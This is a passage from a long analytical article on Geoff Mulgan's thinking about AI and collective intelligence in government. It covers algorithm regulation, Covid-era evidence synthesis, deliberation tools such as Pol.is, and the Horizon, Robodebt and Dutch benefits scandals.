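# Geoff Mulgan on AI in government and public decision-making

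## 1997 to 2019: from the Strategy Unit to a proposed regulator of algorithms

Geoff Mulgan is a British policy adviser and academic who writes about how governments gather facts, weigh them, make decisions and learn from the results. Since the mid-2010s, much of this work has concerned artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that recognise patterns, make predictions and handle language. Tax offices use such systems to spot fraud, hospitals use them to estimate which patients will return, and many public agencies use them to answer routine questions. Mulgan favours most of these uses, but he argues that they help only when the institution can combine the system's output with research, practical experience and the views of the public, and that many institutions do this badly.

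Mulgan came to the subject from inside government. Between 1997 and 2004 he was head of policy in the Prime Minister's office, director of the Performance and Innovation Unit, and director of its successor, the Strategy Unit, according to *Geoff Mulgan* (2025), a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. Before that he had earned a doctorate in telecommunications, reported for the BBC and co-founded the think tank Demos. From 2011 to 2019 he ran Nesta, a charity that uses an endowment to fund and test new ideas. Nesta also invested in AI companies, including the fraud-detection firm Featurespace, so in those years Mulgan was writing about an industry in which his organisation held stakes. He is now a professor at University College London.

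### The Strategy Unit

The Strategy Unit was the Cabinet Office's team for long-term policy analysis. Tom Bentley, then director of Demos, explained the need for it in openDemocracy's *Governance as learning*, a reply to an essay by Mulgan. Governments divide each problem among departments, which lets them trace every pound to somebody's decision, but real problems cross departmental boundaries. Poor health, for example, affects where people can live and whether they can work, and the health ministry controls neither housing nor jobs. The Strategy Unit put people from different fields into one team, had them diagnose the problem before proposing anything, and asked them to consider how it might develop over the long term.

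In February 2004 the Strategy Unit published *Personal Responsibility and Changing Behaviour*, a discussion paper that Mulgan wrote with David Halpern and others. The team gathered findings from psychology and economics on why people act as they do, and worked out what these meant for policies that depend on people changing their habits. Mulgan was probably referring to this work when he recalled, in Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017), an early attempt to map the implications of behavioural economics. Halpern later ran the Behavioural Insights Team, the "nudge unit" that the government set up in 2010, so in this case the analysis was put into practice, though only after six years and a change of government.

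Bentley admired the unit, and quoted an Australian policymaker who thought it produced the best government thinking in the world. But he objected that Mulgan expected too much from learning at the centre. A team in London can design a better policy on child protection, but a particular child's safety depends on how far the local school, health services and social workers trust and talk to one another. Formal procedures for social workers had not reliably prevented failures. Bentley wanted the people who carry out a policy to be able to adjust it as they went. He also wanted citizens to contribute, as they did in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where neighbourhood forums helped to set the budget. Much of what Mulgan proposed after he left government can be read as an attempt to meet Bentley's objection.

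### Government as collective intelligence

Mulgan calls the remedy collective intelligence. In Nesta's *Governing with Collective Intelligence*, he and his colleague Tom Saunders defined it as the ability of a large group, such as a city or a nation, to think and act more intelligently than the sum of its members. The idea is old, and in *Five Principles for Organizing Collective Intelligence* Mulgan took an example from the Greek historian Thucydides. Soldiers needed ladders tall enough to get over a wall, so many of them counted its bricks separately and then compared their totals. Any one man could easily miscount, but the men were unlikely all to make the same mistake, so the comparison gave a better figure than a single careful counter would have. Today more people can take part, and machines can do more of the counting.

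Mulgan applied this to the state in Nesta's *Government operating systems and government as collective intelligence*. He wrote that governments need to observe, assess, plan, imagine, remember and judge, and that in every era the available technology has shaped how they do so. Clay tablets and archives helped them remember, while statistical surveys and the telegraph helped them observe. He then reviewed the newer tools and, for several of these functions, noted where they fall short.

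Observation is the function with the most new equipment. Sensors can measure a factory's emissions continuously, and mobile phones show how people move around a city. Seoul planned its night bus routes from records of where people used their phones at night. In Jakarta, residents could report floods on Twitter, and the system prompted each of them to confirm the report before adding it to a public map. Mulgan saw volume as the limit, because governments already receive more data than they can make sense of. Saunders and Mulgan found that the supply of such data had outstripped demand, partly because few officials had the skills to use it.

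For assessment and planning, the main tool is the predictive algorithm, which uses patterns in past cases to estimate what will happen in a new one. Health services have long used them to predict hospital admissions, and criminal justice systems to predict reoffending. Mulgan thought that machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, might help governments plan for changing needs. He was much less hopeful about large-scale prediction, and remarked that economic forecasting was as problematic as ever. Scale matters because a hospital can check its model against thousands of admissions a year, whereas a finance ministry sees perhaps one recession in a decade, and each has different causes.

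He was more precise about the conditions in *A roadmap for AI*, a Nesta essay of February 2018 on ten ways AI would change government. He wrote that machine learning should work where there is plenty of reliable data and causal relationships are stable. Public data are often neither complete nor clean. Past data also carry past bias. His example was an American test for the risk of reoffending that was based on men and predicts poorly for women. The world the data describe may also change, because most social patterns do not behave like laws of nature. Together these conditions rule out many of the questions ministers most want answered, such as what a new policy will do in circumstances that have not arisen before.

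Mulgan thought memory was the neglected function. He judged that governments generally managed knowledge poorly, even though digital archives let them store far more than they used to and Britain's "What Works" centres collect evidence on which policies succeed. He wanted a more systematic collection that would put formal research alongside the experience of practitioners and citizens. He returned to this idea in his 2026 proposal for "knowledge twins", public accounts of each ministry's beliefs about cause and effect.

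A harder problem was how to judge machines that make or shape decisions. Mulgan suggested that new rules might settle who has the right to inspect an algorithm, but conceded in the same sentence that it would be hard, even impossible, to make sense of complex learning technologies. He repeated the point in 2018, writing that complex systems become opaque even to the people who build them, a view that is hard to reconcile with his support for inspection.

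As a remedy, he urged governments to research their own needs. Governments often spend more than 1% of national income on research and development, but about half tends to go to the military and intelligence agencies. In 2018 he could find no government with a systematic research programme on AI for tax, welfare, schools or criminal justice. He thought that without one, officials would swing between believing the sales talk and giving up in disappointment.

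### Three loops of learning

In *Big Mind* (2017), his book on collective intelligence, Mulgan asked how an institution gets better at these functions. He had noticed that many institutions, including ones with the most advanced technology, act more stupidly than the people who work in them. In an extract published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he described three loops of learning. In the first, a group thinks about things. In the second, it changes the categories it uses to think about them, and in the third, it changes how it thinks.

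Suppose a benefits office looks for fraud with software that gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and staff investigate every claim above 70. After a year they find that most of the people they investigated had done nothing wrong, so they raise the threshold to 80. In this first loop, the office has learned something but still divides claims into honest and fraudulent. Then a caseworker points out that many of the "fraudulent" claimants had irregular hours and had misunderstood how to report them. In the second loop, the office changes its categories by separating fraud from honest error, and sends people who made honest errors a clearer form instead of an investigator. Later, someone asks where the scores come from. The software learned from past investigations, which had mostly covered certain neighbourhoods, so it may have learned where investigators looked rather than where fraud occurs.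 In the third loop, the office changes how it finds things out by checking a random sample of claims and asking claimants and frontline staff what is missing from the records.

Software can do the first loop almost unaided, since adjusting a threshold to past results is an ordinary calculation. The other two are much harder for it if all its data is already sorted into "fraud" and "not fraud". The caseworker knew something that was not in the data, which is probably the clearest reason in Mulgan's early work for keeping people with practical experience close to an automated system.

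Mulgan claimed that the more reflexive a group is, the more intelligent it becomes in the long run. He thought this worked best when people made their predictions explicit, so that failures were visible and others could learn from them, and when they practised "self-suspicion", his term for habitually questioning the patterns that make most sense to them. The qualification "in the long run" matters because an office that redefines fraud every few months cannot compare this year's figures with last year's, and its staff and claimants will struggle to keep up with the rules. Agencies have to judge how often to go round the outer loops, and one under pressure to save money has a strong incentive to stay in the first loop.

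### The Machine Intelligence Commission

In February 2016 Mulgan gave a talk at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, and based a formal proposal on it. *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* called for a new public institution able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms, machine learning tools and uses of big data. Mulgan wrote that working out what needed to be done was at the time "no-one's job", and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee repeated the remark that year in its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*.

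If a police force bought software to estimate whether a suspect would offend again, the Commission could interrogate the force and its supplier, asking which records the software was trained on and what officers do with the score. It could inspect the software by having its own staff examine the system and its results, for instance to see whether it is wrong more often about women than about men. Influence would cover whatever the Commission then did with its findings, from giving advice and holding public discussions to making rules.

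It is less clear how strong that influence should be. In an overview of Nesta's AI work, Mulgan wrote that the Commission would guide behaviour, norms and rules, with "some formal powers of investigation and action". The MPs compared the Commission's powers to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing group of experts that advised governments until ministers closed it in 2011. Mulgan also drew lessons from the regulation of human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy, which is a much tougher model. Britain's fertility regulator, for example, licenses clinics, and a clinic without a licence may not offer IVF. A supplier that did not want to open its software to inspection would treat a commission that licenses very differently from one that advises.

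Mulgan argued for the Commission on the grounds that new technologies benefit the public only if people trust them enough to accept them. He thought people had reason to be wary. In *Political arithmetic*, a Nesta speech a few months later, he mentioned civil servants who had left computer discs in car parks and companies that had lost vast databases. A body with the power to inspect the technologies could establish which uses were safe and say so with some authority. The informed trust that resulted would allow wider use and more experimentation. As warnings, he cited genetically modified crops and personal health data, where he argued that a lack of trust had impeded progress. He also thought companies could not do the job themselves, because the problems were public and the rules would eventually need accountable public power behind them.

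Some of the evidence MPs heard in 2016 supports this view. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory said that people trust airlines because they know the industry is highly regulated and investigators examine every accident thoroughly. Others feared that regulation would come too soon. The trade association techUK warned that heavy rules at this stage could stall innovation and make the UK lose its lead. Mulgan replied that rules for fast-moving technology should be provisional, an approach he developed in 2017 under the name "anticipatory regulation". He argued that regulators should try out rules with firms on a small scale, as Britain's financial regulator does in its "sandboxes", and revise them as they learn. He wrote about drones and gene editing that "a free for all would be the fastest way to kill these industries."

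The link from inspection to trust is harder to establish, because it rests on a handful of comparisons between cases that differ in more than their regulators. People may have accepted IVF and resisted genetically modified crops mainly because IVF can give a couple a child, while the crops offered shoppers very little. Mulgan's speech gives this reading some support, since he described citizens as pragmatic and willing to share even sensitive data if they can see a benefit. If so, a commission would help most with technologies whose benefits are already visible, and could do little to build trust in a system that saves an agency money at the claimant's expense.

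Mulgan continued to doubt that anyone can understand a complex learning system. In September 2019, in Nesta's *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, he described constantly changing systems such as Google Search as far beyond the capacity of any human mind to understand. The proposed Commission could still inspect such systems by testing what they do. An inspector can count how often a risk score is wrong, and for whom, without following the calculation. But the inspector would need access to the system, the data and the eventual outcomes, so the strength of the Commission's legal powers matters more than Mulgan's published descriptions of it suggest.

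### What the government built

The MPs took up part of the idea. In 2016 they recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, which would set out principles and advise the government on regulation, but they left out interrogation and inspection. The government replied in 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were working on the matter. The MPs' committee noted in the introduction to its next inquiry that the two bodies' reports did not address algorithms in general. Late in 2017 ministers announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which they called a "world-first advisory body" and promised to establish in law in due course.

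Nesta presented the Centre as the government's implementation of Nesta's proposal for a Machine Intelligence Commission. That was generous, because the Centre could only review and advise, and had no power to compel anyone to answer questions.

UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, published by the committee in May 2018, went into more detail about what oversight would require. The MPs asked the government to keep a public list of the algorithms with significant effects in central government, and to make a minister responsible for them. Where an algorithm affected people's rights or liberties, the government should by default publish an explanation of how it works. The MPs also saw a gap in the new data protection rules, which gave people some protection against fully automated decisions. If an official rubber-stamps a machine's recommendation, the decision is formally human, and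 a person who does not know that an algorithm was involved cannot object to it.

It was unclear whether the British state could carry out such oversight. In *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, Andrews looked at the evidence from these inquiries and stressed how much more the large technology companies knew than the governments and regulators facing them. He added "discursive capacity", a government's ability to define a problem in its own terms, to the usual list of administrative skills. He pointed out that a senior Facebook executive had helped to shape the UK's AI policy, though the executive had worked elsewhere when he did his original work for the government. A commission that relied on companies to explain their products would have had the same weakness.

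By 2019 Mulgan had lost patience with much of the activity around AI ethics. One inventory listed more than 80 ethical frameworks, but he thought that professional AI ethicists had achieved little, and that journalists, activists, academics who documented abuses, and the officials behind Europe's data protection law had done more. Meanwhile, algorithms were influencing medical treatment, probation and mortgages with very little scrutiny. He suggested that groups of citizens work through particular cases and agree on the constraints under which a use was acceptable, the event that would prompt everyone to reconsider it, and the body that would monitor it, which would still need the ability to do so.

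Ministers never gave the Centre its promised legal basis. In 2020 it completed a review of bias in algorithms and recommended that public bodies be open about algorithms that significantly influence decisions about individuals. By February 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, it was a team inside a ministry. Its most tangible legacy is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021. Public bodies that follow the standard publish a record of what a tool does, why they use it, and how people oversee it. This comes close to the list that MPs had wanted. In 2024 ministers made the records compulsory for central departments, through policy rather than statute, but in January 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33. Departments write their own records and decide what to disclose in them.

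The argument from trust has lasted better than the proposed regulator. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, summarised a paper in which the Tony Blair Institute warned that a lack of trust would undermine the government's plans for growth, and proposed including the public in the development of AI as the remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, has stayed closer to Mulgan's design. It has called for more money for regulators and a central function to oversee legal rules for AI.

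The data protection regulator holds more of the powers Mulgan proposed in 2016 than any other body. It can interrogate an organisation by issuing an information notice, which obliges the organisation to hand over what the regulator asks for. Parliament strengthened this power in 2018, after delays in the investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had used Facebook data to target political messages. Under that year's Data Protection Act, the regulator can also inspect how an organisation handles data, order changes and impose fines. These powers apply only to personal data. If a council uses a faulty model to decide which bridges to repair first, for example, the Act gives nobody the right to examine how the model works.

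## 2020 to 2024: joining data and expertise with public deliberation

Since 2020, Mulgan has used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that governments need several kinds of evidence at once. A minister deciding whether to close schools that spring, for example, needed live data on infections, a model of what would happen to hospitals if schools stayed open, research on how readily children infect adults, and reports from teachers about pupils who were safer at school than at home. Governments also need some way of weighing this evidence, because science could not determine how much children's education should count against the safety of older people. In *Lessons unlearned* (2023), Mulgan wrote that on most of the big decisions it was impossible to "follow the science", as British ministers said they were doing, and that scientists often seemed out of their depth when they had to combine several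 kinds of knowledge.

### How governments used intelligence during Covid-19

In December 2020 a group of British universities set up the International Public Policy Observatory to collect research on the pandemic and report it usefully to policymakers. It had £2 million of public research money, according to The Conversation's *How we're using evidence to tackle net zero*, and Mulgan helped to run it. *Navigating the Crisis*, its study by Mulgan, Marsh and Henggeler of how governments used intelligence, drew on existing research, roundtables and dozens of interviews with senior officials and others in at least 16 countries, from Bangladesh to Finland. The study defined intelligence broadly, to include data, models, research evidence, foresight, creativity and tacit knowledge, which is what people know from practice but have not written down, such as a nurse's sense of which patients will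 struggle at home.

Governments turned out to be good at collecting data. Several tested sewage for the virus, and the UK and South Korea used language software to summarise what citizens said on telephone hotlines and social media. In *The Covid crisis*, Mulgan and Marsh described how Taiwan enforced quarantine with a "digital fence". The government gave telecoms companies the phone numbers of people in quarantine, and the companies used signals from nearby masts to check that each phone had not moved. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, argued that this protected privacy because the phones already exchanged those signals with the masts, and because the constitution limited tracking to 14 days.

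Combining the data was harder. In federal countries such as Germany and Australia, regions kept records to different standards, and even within Berlin the city government sometimes struggled to combine figures from health centres and schools in different districts. Departments reported through separate chains, so health, the economy and wellbeing could seem to be competing goals. Mulgan and colleagues found that models and data paid much more attention to physical health than to mental health or schooling. They thought this was understandable in the first months, but a growing problem once governments had to make trade-offs between them. They also found that even where advice was strong, the centre of government was often bad at combining different kinds of it.

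Interviews can establish what officials believed went wrong, but not whether countries with better systems for combining advice had fewer deaths or kept more children in school. Mulgan has gone further than this evidence supports. In Jericho Chambers' *An Uneasy Interdependence*, a January 2024 interview, he said that some governments had such systems and performed significantly better. Yet during the pandemic, in The New Institute's *Society and government need to act like a single brain*, he had attributed the differences between countries mainly to particular decisions by political and other leaders. Both explanations may be true, but if leadership mattered most, a government could build all the systems he recommends and still do badly.

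### More advice than governments can absorb

Mulgan called this weakness "the synthesis gap" in a December 2021 essay. By synthesis he means combining data, research, experience and public views into a judgment that a decision-maker can act on. Governments had spent years improving the supply of advice, with chief scientists, expert committees and evidence centres, but had done much less to improve their own ability to use it. He told Jericho Chambers that Britain entered the pandemic with a smart chief scientist but "no machinery of synthesis". The Cabinet Office had its scientific advisory committees, but the Treasury refused to have an equivalent for the economy, and the care sector had no channel into the decisions.

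Others have reached similar conclusions about the centre of government. *Power with purpose*, the 2024 report of the Institute for Government's commission, concluded that Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury were not capable of meeting the challenges facing the country. The OECD found that the pandemic had exposed gaps in co-ordination and the use of evidence. These findings suggest that Mulgan's complaint is more than a former insider's nostalgia for the Strategy Unit, but neither shows that a lack of synthesis was the problem.

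Advice is hard to absorb partly because it comes in so many kinds. In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Intelligence for Democracy and Governance*, edited by Boucher, Hallin and Paulson (2023), Mulgan listed 16 kinds of knowledge that governments draw on, including statistics, law, ethics, the experience of police officers and a sense of when parliament might revolt. He conceded that no "meta-theory" ranks them. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a curfew would prevent, and a police chief can say whether officers could enforce it, but no formula converts one answer into the other. Mulgan therefore fell back on what Aristotle called phronesis, practical wisdom that comes from experience and includes an ethical sense.

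AI can help with part of this. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Better results for less money* argues for using it in evidence synthesis, where teams of experts otherwise have to filter and summarise tens of thousands of pieces of research. But evidence synthesis combines many studies of much the same question, such as whether masks reduce infection. Mulgan's kind of synthesis must also weigh the answer alongside the law, the budget and the public's patience. In *Towards A Taxonomy of Synthesizing*, the psychologist Howard Gardner (2023) accepted that computers already do much synthesising better than people, but thought this left open who decides whether to follow the result.

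It is also hard to tell whether a government has synthesised well, because a minister who weighs everything and chooses badly afterwards looks much like one who weighed nothing. Mulgan's best answer, in the same handbook chapter, is his earlier advice to make predictions explicit, which would at least let outsiders tell bad luck from bad reasoning.

### Generative shared intelligence

In July 2024 Mulgan combined these ideas into a general programme for government in *Generative Shared Intelligence (GSI)* (Mulgan, 2024). He argued that governments have traditionally relied on law and money, and should now treat intelligence as equally central.

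*Intelligence* means that a government should organise every kind of knowledge it needs, in every field, as it has long done for national security. *Shared* means that it should stop hoarding what it knows. Some secrets must remain, but Mulgan thinks most intelligence becomes more useful when departments exchange it and the public can see it, add to it and correct it. *Generative* means that a government should keep producing new solutions and help renew the economy, politics and the natural world. The word does not refer to generative AI here. This is the loosest of the three demands, since almost any successful policy could count as meeting it.

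Mulgan then set out twelve measures, from common digital systems to new training for officials. He wants the centre of government to have more capacity, a more networked structure and the power to move resources quickly as pressures change. He also wants named "curators" who would make sure that knowledge about a problem reaches the people working on it. If hospitals discharge patients who have nowhere to live, for example, a curator for homelessness would have to make sure the housing ministry knew.

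Mulgan calls synthesis the most vital capability of government, and proposes strong central teams to do it. These teams would have "policy steering rooms", where ministers and officials can look at the facts, the research and possible innovations together. He admits that adding people to co-ordinate creates overheads that tend to grow, and says governments would have to simplify radically at the same time, including by closing institutions they no longer need.

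His measure on risk is based on the view that prediction is impossible. He wants a central team to scan for threats, run simulations and issue warnings, using methods from international security and reports from citizens who notice trouble early. But his own experience suggests that warnings are not enough unless the state keeps checking whether its plans fit the danger. Mulgan recalled in *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Intelligence for Democracy and Governance* that the Strategy Unit had helped to create the framework that identified a pandemic as the UK's top risk. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

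### Which questions to open up

The measure on public engagement calls for the right method for each task. Mulgan had already worked out much of the detail in *Democracy as collective intelligence*, an essay for the participation charity Involve. He divided a democratic decision into stages: framing the question, picking out issues on which action is possible, generating options, scrutinising them, deciding, and later checking whether the decision worked. He thought the early stages could be much more open than the decision itself, which needs strict rules.

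Mulgan would use citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of the public hears evidence and deliberates, for long-term dilemmas that the main parties struggle with, such as social care and pensions. He would pair each assembly with an expert commission. Together they would agree on a diagnosis, explore a small range of options, and then make recommendations to parliament, with open sessions online and around the country. For local spending, he is willing to let residents decide for themselves through participatory budgeting.

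Online tools such as Pol.is suit the stages before a decision, when a government wants to learn what large numbers of people think and where opponents agree. In 2022, Austria combined Pol.is with a national climate assembly. The assembly met over six weekends, while more than 5,000 people took part in five Pol.is conversations that fed into it (Gelauff, 2026, *It Takes Three to Converse*).

Mulgan wrote that it makes little sense to promote public participation on many technical issues, though he did not say which. The encryption standard for a tax database is presumably one. The boundary is hard to draw, however, because a technical choice can decide who has to pay back a benefit. The people a formula applies to may know at once that it is wrong, even if the general public has nothing useful to say about it.

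### How Pol.is groups opinions

A Pol.is conversation begins with short statements written by the organiser, such as "The high street should be closed to cars". Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements for others to vote on. They cannot reply to one another, which removes the usual way arguments start.

The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. If a town has 80 statements, each person's votes are a point in a space of 80 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, reduces this to a flat map that keeps as much of the difference between people as two dimensions can hold. People who voted alike end up close together. A clustering algorithm then puts each person in the group whose average position is nearest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until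 the groups stop changing. The software tries two to five groups and, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), picks the number using a score for how well the groups separate.

Pol.is then identifies statements that people in every group support. Suppose that 60 people want fewer cars in the centre and 40 want more parking. All of the 60 and none of the 40 agree with closing the high street, while 33 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 agree with running buses after midnight. Closing the street wins a plain vote by 60 to 55. Pol.is in effect multiplies the share of support in each group, apart from a small correction for groups with few votes. The street scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the buses score 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30, so the buses rank higher.

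This method helps people find common ground but is poorly suited to settling whether to close the street. Organisers also usually trust the groups more than they should. Gelauff examined 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each, and pointed out that the software can report only two to five groups, whatever the public's views. Because each new grouping starts from the previous one, an analyst cannot reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements, and organisers influenced the result by writing and rejecting statements and choosing whom to invite. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once a conversation closes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the clustering can leave some people in a group whose average opinion is far from their own.

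The number of participants is another limit. In the handbook chapter, Mulgan described vTaiwan, the Taiwanese process that made Pol.is famous, as "involving millions in decision-making". In a vTaiwan exercise that researchers studied in December 2024, 104 people voted online and 44 attended the workshop. The workshop participants were self-selected, so they could offer ideas and objections but could not represent the public as a citizens' assembly is meant to.

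### An AI mediator

Pol.is sorts statements that people have written. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in *Science* of a language model that writes new ones. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the draft that ranked highest. Members criticised that draft, and the system revised it in response.

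For comparison, the researchers also asked one participant in each group to write such statements. Members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority position. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the UK population.

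The 56% preference for the machine is modest, and the comparison was with ordinary participants rather than professional mediators. The system also did not check facts, so a group could converge on something false. The experiment does show that a machine can draft a fair summary of a disagreement at a scale no team of mediators could match. That would be useful in Mulgan's early stages, when a government needs to understand which options people could accept.

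Researchers have since asked what people lose when software mediates between them. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that assemblies build "deliberative muscles", capacities that citizens keep only by using them. In DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, the same team warns that too much automation may remove the friction that makes assemblies valuable. Participants in the DeepMind study wrote to a machine and never had to face the person they disagreed with. The method used to summarise opinions matters too. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of opinion, and people felt better represented by one based on voting theory than by the one from Pol.is.

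Mulgan still favours the tools. In Demos' *Work in Progress* (2026), he and Alex Fischer drew on more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries and called for deliberate investment in "cognitive infrastructure" to help democracies use collective intelligence.

### Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Mulgan warned that data and AI, without a broader view of intelligence, risk fuelling new scandals like Horizon in the UK, Robodebt in Australia and "the various AI scandals in the Netherlands". He has inside knowledge of the Horizon case.

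Horizon was accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Bugs could make a branch's accounts look short of money. The Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. *Mind the Gap* (Lawrence, 2025) treats the affair as a case of technology built without regard to human needs. Mulgan had represented Number 10 when the government was deciding what to do with the project. He told Jericho Chambers that he had warned bluntly that the technology looked flawed, and that others buried the subject as too difficult. He blamed a lack of technical expertise at the top and a wish not to alienate Japanese investors, and thought subpostmasters should have helped to design the system. The affair fits his argument only in part, because by his own account he had given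 the centre of government the knowledge it needed.

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's welfare department ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department knew a person's annual income from tax records, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13, had an annual income of A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore treated the person as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing.

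Suppose, as a simplification, that a claimant may earn A$100 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The invented A$500 would cut the benefit by A$200 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights the person would appear to owe A$2,600. The person actually owed nothing. Officials had used averages before, but mainly as a reason to investigate, such as by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

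The calculation was also biased, although it used no information about race or sex. It was correct for people with a steady wage, because their average income equalled their actual income. The errors therefore affected casual workers, seasonal workers and students who had worked for part of the year. These people were also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

In the Dutch affair, bias was built into the software more directly. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on past applications for childcare benefit to give new ones a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand, but could not see from the system why a score was high. Parents who had made small mistakes,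 or could not document a small payment, often had to repay a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021.

A model trained on past checks can make such bias worse, as with the fraud software in the three loops example. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, and 5% of the applications in each group contain mistakes. If officials check 100 of the Dutch applications and 400 of the foreign ones, they will find about 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that counts the mistakes found but ignores the number of checks will rate foreign applicants as four times as risky, which will lead officials to check even more of them. Deleting nationality from the data may not help much, because the model can pick up the same pattern from language or address.

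Of the three systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning. Horizon was ordinary but buggy accounting software, and anyone could have checked Robodebt's central calculation by hand. Even in the Netherlands, much of the harm came from harsh repayment rules and from investigations that did not depend on the model. Mulgan's examples therefore support a warning about automated decisions in general better than one about AI. They also weaken the idea that opacity is the main danger, since Robodebt's calculation was the least opaque of the three and still produced claims against more than 400,000 people.

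His remedy needs a similar adjustment. Mulgan asks for "plenty of human engagement and oversight", but the Dutch officials who reviewed applications already provided a form of human oversight, and they had little basis for rejecting a score without knowing the reasons for it. In Australia, broader intelligence was also available. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, frontline staff objected, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that debts calculated this way were invalid. The department accepted the rulings in those individual cases without appealing, but kept sending out demands for more than two years. Better synthesis would have put the warnings in front of ministers, but none of Mulgan's twelve measures would have required the department to stop.

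## 2025 to 2026: public models of cause and effect, maintained with AI

By the end of 2025 Mulgan was giving AI a bigger role in his plans for government, though still as one kind of intelligence among several. That December he gave a talk to UK policy designers, *Design, Policy and Government*. His first proposal was to make shared intelligence central to every department and agency, and his fifth was about AI. He thought AI could change almost every aspect of government, but that good results would depend on quick experiments, new ways of buying technology, shared data and evidence, and new combinations of AI with collective intelligence.

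A month later, in *Strength Without Weight* (Mulgan, 2026), he argued for a state that is powerful but has less bureaucracy. He complained that most governments divide intelligence among departments and then among professions, so that statisticians, forecasters and science advisers work separately even on the same problem. He wrote that AI now makes it far easier to "scan, synthesise and design", and lets an organisation do steps in parallel that it used to do one at a time. He also wanted new public institutions to learn from firms that use layers of automated decision-making, but did not say which public decisions he would automate.

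The essay asked governments to set explicit goals and learn from constant feedback. In September 2026 Mulgan added a proposal that would let outsiders inspect the reasoning that connects a policy to its goal.

### What goes into a knowledge twin

*Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) proposed that each ministry, agency or cross-departmental programme keep a public account of what it believes causes what in its field. Every policy already rests on such beliefs. A ministry that pays for school breakfasts, for example, believes that hungry children learn less and that the breakfasts will reach them. The ministry would write these beliefs down, attach the evidence, and revise the entry as the evidence changed. The name comes from digital twins, which are simulations of real things, such as bridges, updated with live data.

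Mulgan takes economics as his precedent. Governments publish economic data, models and forecasts because they have to persuade markets that they know what they are doing, and bodies such as the Institute for Fiscal Studies examine the assumptions. He wants the same openness and scrutiny in other fields, since people who pay for a programme, or whose freedom it limits, can reasonably ask why anyone expects it to work.

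Economics has two advantages that most other fields lack. The first is that financial markets react quickly to policy. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without an official forecast, and bond prices fell so sharply that it reversed most of them within weeks. A ministry with a wrong theory of truancy would face no such reaction. The second is that Britain's official forecasts come from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which is independent of the Treasury and must report every year on how accurate it has been. Mulgan would have each ministry curate its own twin, so each would have a reason to judge its own programmes favourably.

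Work on a twin starts with choosing questions. Some come from political promises, and others from risks such as cyberattacks or opportunities such as quantum computing. UK departments already publish lists of what they want researchers to find out, called Areas of Research Interest. Mulgan turned to the Netherlands for a way to involve the public. In 2015, two Dutch ministers set up a task force to shape the country's science agenda. It advertised on television talk shows and at music festivals for challenging questions that science could answer within ten years. People sent in 11,700, which the organisers grouped into 140 key questions and 25 broader "routes", such as the sustainable production of safe and healthy food. These have since guided research funding.

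On average, each key question represented more than 80 of the originals, so the grouping mattered. Someone who asks why their mother cannot find a carer may be asking about wages, immigration or robots, and whoever groups the question decides which researchers will try to answer it. Software could now do the first sort in minutes, but officials would still have to choose the sorting method. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) tested four ways of using software to read 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for preferring one.

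The second step is to gather data. Mulgan praises a British dataset that links education and tax records, which lets officials see what former pupils go on to earn. He also says unreliable labour market figures have recently left the UK government unsure what to do.

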